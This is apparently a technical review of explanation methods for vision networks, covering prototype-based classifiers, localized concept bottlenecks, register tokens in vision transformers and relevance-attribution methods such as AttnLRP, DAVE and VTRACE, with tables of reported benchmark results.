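Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three successors, all built on ResNet-34. TesNet measures similarity by projecting a vector onto the prototype instead of computing a distance, ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The table also gives the best results obtained with a modified training procedure they call compensation.

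| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy, original / altered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 / 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, compensated | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 / 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 / 75.8 |
| TesNet, compensated | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 / 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 / 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, compensated | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 / 77.4 |
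| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 / 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, compensated | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 / 78.0 |

An ordinary ProtoPNet's highest similarity score fell by almost a quarter even though every pixel in the box stayed the same, so the boxed patch alone did not produce the match. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-34, the score fell by only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field.

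The activation change is less suitable for comparing networks, because it also depends on the similarity formula. In ProtoPNet, doubling the squared distance from 0.0015 to 0.003 lowers the similarity from about 6.5 to 5.8, or 11%, so a small shift in the features can look like a large effect. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet is stable mainly because of its different formula, since it remained stable when they removed its special loss terms. The location change depends mostly on which similarities are highest, and ProtoPool did worst by that measure.

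The alterations are also adversarial, so an ordinary change of background might reduce the similarity much less, and the size of the loss doesn't measure how much the background contributed to the original match. A small loss doesn't prove that the match is independent of the background either, because a limited search may miss the most harmful change.

### Training the match to stay in the box

Compensation combines an extra loss with masking augmentation. To compute the loss, the network processes each training picture twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's high-similarity region blacked out. The loss penalises differences between the two similarity maps. Masking augmentation covers one to six random rectangles with noise or grey in about half of the training pictures.

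Masking augmentation alone cut ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 78.6%. The extra loss alone, at its highest weight, cut the activation change to 2.9%, but accuracy on the altered pictures was 66.5%, slightly lower than without compensation. For TesNet, masking without the extra loss worked best, which also avoids the second pass through the network that lengthens training by about 40%.

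These gains are more convincing than if the test had used the same black or grey masks as the training. However, compensation does not narrow the receptive field. It makes the network less responsive to outside pixels on the pictures and attacks that Sacha and colleagues tried, but such pixels could still matter in another picture.

### Proto-BagNets

*This actually looks like that* obtains a guarantee by changing the architecture. It describes Proto-BagNets, which replace ProtoPNet's convolutional layers with a BagNet, so each vector depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. In the ResNet-50 that served for comparison, the receptive field is 427 pixels wide. (The figure of 483 given earlier belongs to a version of ResNet-50 with its strides in different layers.)

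The task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of 496 by 496 pixels. The network had five prototypes for healthy scans and five for scans with drusen. Because drusen often occur in several places, each prototype's score was the average of its five highest similarities instead of the highest one. Each prototype counted only towards its own class. Additional loss terms kept the similarity maps sparse and the prototypes different from one another.

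| Network | Accuracy | Share of drusen scans detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| BagNet | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Proto-BagNet | 0.968 | 0.940 |

On the 498 test scans, these figures amount to about 16 errors for the Proto-BagNet and one for ProtoPNet, though *This actually looks like that* calls the performance comparable. The plain BagNet made about six errors, so the small patches can't account for the whole drop in accuracy. The paper suggests that other changes, such as the averaging and the added loss terms, lower accuracy.

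In exchange, the displayed patch contains every pixel that can affect the match. Displaying the matched vector's receptive field would achieve the same for a ProtoPNet, but the box would cover nearly the whole scan. Even with a BagNet, the patch has to come from the receptive field. The usual box around the top 5% of the similarity map surrounded the entire retina because the evidence was scattered.

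They also masked everything except the five best patches for each prototype. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.9916 before masking and 0.9918 after. The architecture explains most of this stability. The visible patches keep the same similarity to each prototype, so a prototype's score can change only if a partly or fully masked patch matches it better. This explanation doesn't apply to a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, where masking can change every vector in the grid.

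An ophthalmologist had marked the drusen in 40 test scans, and on average 84% of the five best patches for the drusen prototypes contained some. This localization score is useful here because it measures how often patches that match a drusen prototype actually show drusen. The guarantee about pixels doesn't ensure that they do, since two patches can be close in feature space without looking alike to a person.

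### Prototypes that count only in certain places

ProtoPNet records where the best match was but doesn't use the location. A woodpecker's head counts equally in the top left and bottom right of the grid. For a weather map this is a serious limitation, because an area of low pressure means something different over another region. Barnes, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *This Looks Like That There*, therefore gave each prototype a grid of learned positive weights, one for each position. Their network, ProtoLNet, multiplies the similarities by these weights before it takes the maximum:

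score of prototype j = maxₚ sⱼ(p) · sim(zₚ, prototype j)

Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 6 at a position with weight 0.1 and a similarity of 4 at a position with weight 1. ProtoPNet would use the 6, while ProtoLNet multiplies each similarity by its weight, which gives 0.6 and 4, and uses the 4.

Barnes and colleagues first tested ProtoLNet on artificial maps with positive and negative anomalies in the four quadrants. One class had negative anomalies in the upper left and lower right, a second had positive anomalies in the upper left and lower left, and the third contained all remaining combinations. ProtoLNet classified 96% of the maps correctly. Without location weights, its accuracy was 32%, about the same as guessing. An ordinary convolutional network reached 98%.

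ProtoLNet also classified the phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pattern of tropical wind and rainfall that moves eastwards over 30 to 60 days. The network received maps of winds at two heights and of outgoing heat radiation, and assigned them to one of eight phases or an inactive state. Its accuracy was 73%, while the version without location weights never exceeded 30%. An ordinary network reached 58% in this run, but was slightly more accurate than ProtoLNet in most repetitions. For 14 October 2008, the strongest evidence for the classification was a resemblance to conditions over the western Indian Ocean on 18 November 1914, and the prototype's location weights were high only at those longitudes.

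ProtoPNet uses location only to show where it found its evidence, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether the location shown is correct, as the example with swapped rows and columns shows. ProtoLNet uses location as part of the evidence and can't classify the maps without it. But its accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct display either, because its weights belong to positions in the feature grid, not to pixels. If the convolutional layers shifted every feature one position to the left, training could shift the weights by the same amount. The network would be just as accurate, but a display that ignored the shift would point to the wrong longitudes.

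Barnes and colleagues show the receptive field of each prototype, which makes the displayed location trustworthy. Their networks have only two or three convolutional layers, so this field is much smaller than the map.

### A map for each named concept

A prototype is a piece of a training picture, and the user must work out what it represents. A concept bottleneck instead makes the network classify by named concepts, such as "a flashing light". Earlier concept bottlenecks computed one number per concept for the whole picture. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduces SALF-CBM, which keeps a 7-by-7 map for each concept.

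A GPT language model generates the concepts by listing typical features of each class and things commonly seen around it. The list for ImageNet has 4,741 concepts. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts, supplies the training targets. The method draws a red circle with a radius of 32 pixels at each of the 49 grid positions in turn on the training picture, and CLIP scores how well the circled picture matches the name of each concept. The circle makes CLIP respond more to the marked region.

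A layer of 1-by-1 kernels learns to reproduce these targets from the features of a pretrained network. The classifier pools each concept map into a single number and computes each logit as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SALF-CBM reached 76.26% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network. When Benou and Riklin Raviv restricted both to a small number of nonzero weights, SALF-CBM reached 75.32% and the original network 74.35%.

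If the pooling is an average, the logit is exactly a sum over concepts and positions, plus a constant. The concept maps are weighted sums of the feature maps, so summing them with a class's weights gives a class activation map. SALF-CBM usefully divides this map among named concepts, but its positions correspond to image locations no more closely than those in any other class activation map.

The red circle doesn't limit which pixels affect the value at each position either. Benou and Riklin Raviv describe its radius as defining a receptive field, but CLIP still processes the whole picture, and they chose the circle because it preserves the global context. CLIP may match a circled grey blur to "a keyboard" because there is a monitor above it. The concept layer can learn this association, and the ResNet-50 features beneath that layer can also depend on the monitor.

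Training on the targets rewards the network for putting concepts in the right place, which training on class labels alone doesn't. But a layer of 1-by-1 kernels can't move information between positions, so it can't correct a shift in the features it receives.

In a segmentation test, Benou and Riklin Raviv used the class names as concepts and compared the maps with outlines of the objects. The maps overlapped the outlines by 58.3% on average, versus 53.3% for Grad-CAM on the same kind of network. Since CLIP had provided a target for every position, the result mainly shows that the layer learned to locate named objects.

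Users can also edit a concept map and run the classifier again. In one example, the network misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter. Raising the values for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" at the traffic light corrected the prediction. With average pooling, the same increase over an equally large patch of sky would also have corrected it, because the classifier uses only each map's total.

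If each region were cropped instead of circled, and the features came from a BagNet, the features at each position would depend only on a limited part of the image. The network would then have to recognise the keyboard without using the monitor as context.

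## Vision transformers, where attention mixes locations

A BagNet ties every score to a small patch by never combining distant parts of the picture. A vision transformer also starts from small patches, but every layer combines information from all of them. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A linear layer turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a token. The network also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final value represents the whole picture (Lappe and Giese, 2025, *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*).

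In an attention layer, each token i supplies a key and a value vᵢ, both computed from its vector. Token j compares a query of its own with all the keys, and a softmax turns the results into weights aⱼᵢ. Its output is the weighted average of the values:

oⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ · vᵢ

A residual connection adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, and a small dense network then processes each token separately. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every token's receptive field covers the whole image after one layer, while a ResNet-50 needs many layers to reach that far.

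### Two patches

Suppose an image has two patches with values 4 and 0, and each output is the average of the two inputs. Both outputs are 2, and they stay 2 if the patches swap places. A map over the final positions gives each patch half the credit in both cases, so it doesn't show which patch supplied the evidence.

A method that goes back to the inputs can still recover the location information. If the logit is the sum of the two outputs, the patch with value 4 contributes 0.5 · 4 = 2 to each output and the empty patch contributes nothing, so the correct scores for the first picture are (4, 0). The problem affects methods that stop at the last layer, such as class activation maps.

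The residual connection weakens the mixing by adding each position's own input to its output. The outputs for the first picture are then 6 and 2, so the map now favours the correct patch but still gives a quarter of the total to the empty one. How closely a token still describes its own patch therefore depends on the trained weights, and researchers have to measure it.

### High-norm tokens and registers

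*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that some patch tokens in several large networks had largely stopped describing their patches. These few tokens had a much greater norm (vector length) than the rest. Most were in uninformative background areas and appeared as bright spots in attention maps, which show the weights that the class token gives to the patches. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses these positions to store information about the whole picture. When they trained the networks with extra input tokens, called registers, to hold this information, the spots disappeared.

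Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on DINOv2-G, a network with about 1.1 billion parameters trained on unlabelled images. They treated the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers and trained a linear layer to recover various facts from a single token.

| Task | Ordinary token | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the token's grid position, accuracy | 45.5% | 7.6% |
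| Average distance from the true position | 0.67 | 7.41 |
| Reconstructing the patch's pixels, error | 337 | 926 |
| Classifying the whole picture, accuracy | 50.0% | 68.3% |

Outlier tokens in DINOv2-G hold more information about the whole image and less about their own patch than ordinary tokens do. They are also about 2.5 times as likely to lie in areas where neighbouring patches look alike.

The pattern is less uniform in other networks. Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers to networks with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in smaller ones such as OpenCLIP-B. In that network, image class was predicted more accurately from outliers than from ordinary tokens (69.5% against 59.2%), but a token's exact position was also predicted slightly more accurately from outliers (8.2% against 6.8%). Wrong position predictions were further off for outliers.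 These results only weakly support the claim that outliers lose their location.

Transformers that shrink their grid in stages behave differently again. In Swin-S, pixels could be reconstructed more accurately from outlier tokens than from ordinary ones. In PVT-b2, an outlier's position could be predicted from the token with 100% accuracy, but outliers that always occurred in the same place would give the same score even if they didn't store their position. Baxevanakis and colleagues also point out that bright spots in an attention map don't always coincide with high norms; in DINOv2-L, some had ordinary norms.

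Retraining a large network to add registers takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add them to a network that is already trained. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers appeared after the dense network in the sixth layer, and fewer than ten of its neurons seemed to drive them. Jiang and colleagues copied each such neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the chosen positions. Jiang and colleagues could also arrange several outliers to draw a heart in the attention map, so a bright spot there need not reflect anything about the pixels beneath it.

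They then moved the outliers to an extra token outside the picture. With DINOv2 ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for a version trained with registers. A segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. Unsupervised object discovery, which depends on clean local features, improved by about 20 percentage points. The outliers had to be moved rather than removed, because setting the neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

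### Clean maps of a small contribution

Registers make attention maps look better, but they also give the class token another source of information. In the last attention layer, its output is now

o = Σ (over patches) aᵢ · vᵢ + Σ (over registers) aⱼ · vⱼ

and the attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. If two patches have weights of 0.08 and 0.02 and a register has 0.9, the rescaled map shows 1 and 0.25. It would look the same if the patches had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the register had none.

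Lappe and Giese measured how much this matters in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. On photographs from the MS COCO dataset, the class token attended mainly to patches in the two smaller networks and more to registers in the two larger ones. They then recomputed the last attention layer with only the patches or only the registers, and compared the results with the full output using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors place the same pictures close together. The patch-only outputs matched the full outputs almost perfectly in the smaller networks. In the largest network, the patch-only outputs matched poorly and the register-only outputs were closer.

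For one picture, the cosine between the patch contribution and the full attention output of the largest network was −0.0092, so the vectors were nearly at right angles even though the attention map was clean. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this extreme for every picture.

They also trained a classifier on full outputs, with one example per class, and tested it on patch-only outputs. It did poorly for the two larger networks. This may be partly because the classifier had never seen patch-only outputs, a weakness the alignment result doesn't have.

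The information in the registers also came from the image, since earlier layers moved it there, but the last attention map can't show which patches it came from. Removing the registers doesn't guarantee a faithful map either. Lappe and Giese found that the class token itself can gather information in earlier layers and carry it past the last attention layer through the residual connection. They recommend building future networks without registers and without that connection for the class token. Such a network's attention maps might be easier to interpret, but the patch tokens in its last layer could still contain information from other locations in the image.

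### Attention rollout

Attributing an output to input patches requires tracing the mixing through all the layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, does this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. In the two-patch example, this gives the correct result that each output comes half from the left patch and half from the right.

The product of the attention matrices tends to become diffuse. These matrices have no negative entries, so the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved for positive-only relevance rules can occur here too. Even if two patches each give themselves a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1 in every layer, after the twelve layers of ViT-B each patch's weights are about 0.53 for itself and 0.47 for the other.

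Rollout also leaves out the values. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a value of zero contributes nothing, but rollout gives it half the credit. The product also doesn't depend on the class, so both classes get the same map in a picture of a cat and a dog. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that rollout maps are diffuse and fail standard tests of faithfulness. Chefer and colleagues (2021) made the maps depend on the class by weighting the attention matrices with gradients.

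### Relevance rules for attention and normalization

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the values into account, but its basic rule is meant for weighted sums with fixed weights. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture, and the derivative of a product counts the result twice, as it did with DeepLIFT. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the output is 3, but each factor gets a score of 3, for a total of 6. A rule for products can instead give each factor 1.5, so that the scores add up to the output.

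Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles too. Gradient times input therefore gives scores that sum to zero, and the relevance is lost. If the standard deviation is treated as a constant, the first output is (x1 − x2)/2, and its contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output value of 1.

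Early versions of LRP for transformers covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads but did not propagate relevance all the way to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some later implementations skipped the dense networks between the attention layers. Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024, with rules for attention, including its softmax, and for the other layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and takes a single backward pass.

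Splitting the attribution equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies is a convention. The split restores the total, but the product itself gives no reason to assign half to each factor.

### DAVE: holding the mixing fixed

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, give the attention weights no share. They write each layer as a matrix L(X) that depends on its input X and then multiplies that input. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

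derivative = L(X) + (change in L with the input) · X

DAVE keeps only L(X). For the function x · x at x = 3, this gives a score of 3 · 3 = 9, the value of the function, while gradient times input gives 18. In the two-patch example, DAVE gives the correct scores (4, 0) when it holds the attention weights at 0.5. B-cos networks obtain their maps in the same way, by treating the cosines as constants.

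Some attribution methods for vision transformers, such as DAVE, do not credit a location for influencing where the network attends. If a litter box makes the network attend to a cat's ear, DAVE credits the ear for the information the attention layer takes from it, but not the box for directing attention there. AttnLRP propagates some relevance back through the softmax, so it can credit the box.

The pixel map from L(X) still contains grid patterns, which come from the patches and from attention. To suppress them, Wróbel and colleagues rotate the picture by up to 20 degrees in either direction, add a little noise, compute the map and rotate it back. They average 50 such maps and multiply the result by the picture. Once the maps are rotated back, a cat's ear is in the same place in all of them, but the grid, which doesn't turn with the picture, is in a different place in each and blurs when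 averaged. For a single picture, the products of L(X) and the input add up to the logit, apart from the biases, but the values in the averaged map may not.

The paper compares the methods on ImageNet with two pointing games. It describes the grid score as showing whether the highest-scoring location falls in the target region, and the energy score as the share of the attribution inside the object's box.

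| Method | Grid, ViT-B (%) | Grid, DeiT-III-B (%) | Energy, ViT-B (%) | Energy, DeiT-III-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.0 | 55.3 | 67.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 55.0 | 52.3 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |

DAVE had the best grid score on all four networks tested, but its lead ranged from 1.4 to 11.9 points. On ViT-B, its energy score was worse than that of Chefer and colleagues' much coarser maps. Averaging over noise can't fully explain DAVE's good results, since SmoothGrad, which also averages over noise, reached only 34.3% on the grid with ViT-B.

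DAVE also scored higher than the built-in maps of two B-cos transformers. For the plain version, the grid score rose from 79.7% to 84.0% and the energy score from 69.4% to 78.6%. For the version that begins with convolutional layers, the grid score rose only from 87.7% to 88.4%. These higher localization scores don't make DAVE's maps more faithful, because DAVE averages over altered copies of the picture, while the built-in map describes exactly how the network computed the logit for the given picture.

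To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels in order of score, lowest first, and tracked the class probability. On both ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, the probability fell least when DAVE supplied the scores. This is better evidence than the pointing games because it measures the network's response, though it has the usual weakness that images with missing pixels are unfamiliar to the network.

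### Tracing an answer through generated text

A vision-language model receives a picture and a question and writes its answer one token at a time, often after a passage of reasoning. Each new token can depend directly on the image tokens or on the text the model has already written. If an officer's cap leads the model to write "badge" and the answer then depends on that word, a method that measures only direct influence on the answer will miss the cap.

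Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this with VTRACE. For every pair of tokens, they measure how well the earlier token's contribution through attention agrees with the total change that attention makes to the later one. They first subtract the average contribution of all image tokens or all text tokens, depending on the earlier token's type, and at the end they keep only positive results. This gives a matrix W of direct influences. Multiplying W by itself gives the influence through one intermediate token, and further powers give longer paths. VTRACE adds them all up:

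R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and γ sets how much longer paths count. The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards in the text.

Suppose the cap influences the answer directly by 0.05, "wearing" by 0.4 and "badge" by 0.5, and "wearing" and "badge" influence the answer by 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. Each indirect path contributes 0.2, so with γ = 1 the total is 0.45, nine times the direct influence. In the actual example, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by the best single path and 2nd when VTRACE counted all paths.

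Image tokens also tend to rank below text tokens. When a model correctly counted two dogs, neither of two earlier methods placed an image patch among its ten highest-scoring tokens. VTRACE corrects for this by rescaling the image scores to match the image's share of the effect on the response. To estimate that share, it masks the whole image, the whole prompt, and both together, and measures how far the probability of the response falls each time. In the dog example, seven of its ten highest-scoring tokens were image patches.

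Yuan and colleagues tested the methods on six sets of visual questions with the model Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured insertion and deletion scores by the likelihood of the model's original response. Averaged over the six sets, the results for three of the methods were:

| Method | Insertion, image tokens only | Deletion, image tokens only | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
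| Attention rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

VTRACE did better than AttnLRP on every set. Most of the gain seems to come from the indirect paths. In a separate comparison, leaving them out lowered the insertion score for image tokens from 0.631 to 0.578, about AttnLRP's level. Leaving out the rescaling, which uses the same kind of masking as the test, made little difference. For about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed 31 gigabytes of memory and AttnLRP needed 87.

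However, the test keeps the generated text fixed. Removing the cap can lower the probability of the word "badge", but the word stays in place for the rest of the response. The scores therefore don't show what the model would answer if it reasoned again without the cap.

The trace also ends at the image tokens that enter the language model. A separate vision encoder has already processed the picture, and in Qwen3-VL that encoder is a vision transformer, so the token at the cap's position may contain information from the officer's face or the background. The test can't detect this because it removes the same tokens. VTRACE can show which image tokens the response drew on, but tracing those tokens back to pixels requires a method such as AttnLRP or DAVE for the encoder.

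### Is the difficulty fundamental?

Elisha and colleagues argue that localization in vision transformers is a fundamental challenge. Their method, ConEx, finds named concepts such as "yellow beak" in a convolutional network's features and maps them onto the picture. For transformers, it scores how important a concept is to a class but does not locate the concept in the picture.

One of their reasons is that transformer tokens are "position-agnostic", because attention doesn't force them to stay tied to the grid. That is true of the architecture but not of every trained network. The linear layer that predicted the positions of ordinary DINOv2-G tokens was off by 0.67 positions on average, while always guessing the centre would have been off by 14.15. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's training, which includes predicting the content of masked patches. The tie was much weaker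 in OpenCLIP-B, where the error was 3.87, compared with 5.35 for guessing the centre.

Elisha and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that attention does not erase local content early on. They averaged the tokens over regions that show a concept and compared the result with the concept's vector. In ViT-B, the mean cosine was 0.49 in the first layer, 0.54 in the sixth and 0.40 in the twelfth, whereas early erasure would probably have lowered it by the sixth layer.

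Relevance methods assume that the output divides into separate contributions. Attention violates this assumption, which is another objection to using these methods on transformers, but ordinary convolutional networks violate it too. When a ReLU saturates, there is more than one way to divide its output between two pixels, and a ResNet-50 has receptive fields as wide as the image. Transformers reach that width in earlier layers and also multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so the choice of relevance rule matters more for them.

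Attribution scores can be finer than a vision transformer's patches. Elisha and colleagues warn that a beak may be split across several 16-pixel patches, but the first layer is linear in the pixels, so methods like DAVE can compute a score for each pixel. It is unknown whether these pixel scores are correct, because boxes around whole objects are too coarse to test them.

Their argument is stronger for separate concepts. If a yellow beak and a black eye lie in neighbouring patches, a map for the class "hornbill" doesn't show how much each contributed as a concept, and DAVE doesn't attempt this. However, they present this as an open problem and don't prove that it can't be solved.

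DAVE raised the best grid score on DeiT-III-B from 53.8% to 65.8%, but this gain doesn't prove that location is preserved, because every part of the grid could still affect every logit. Rao and colleagues avoided this problem in convolutional networks by disconnecting the cells. One could do the same in a transformer by setting the attention weights between cells to zero and giving each cell its own class token.
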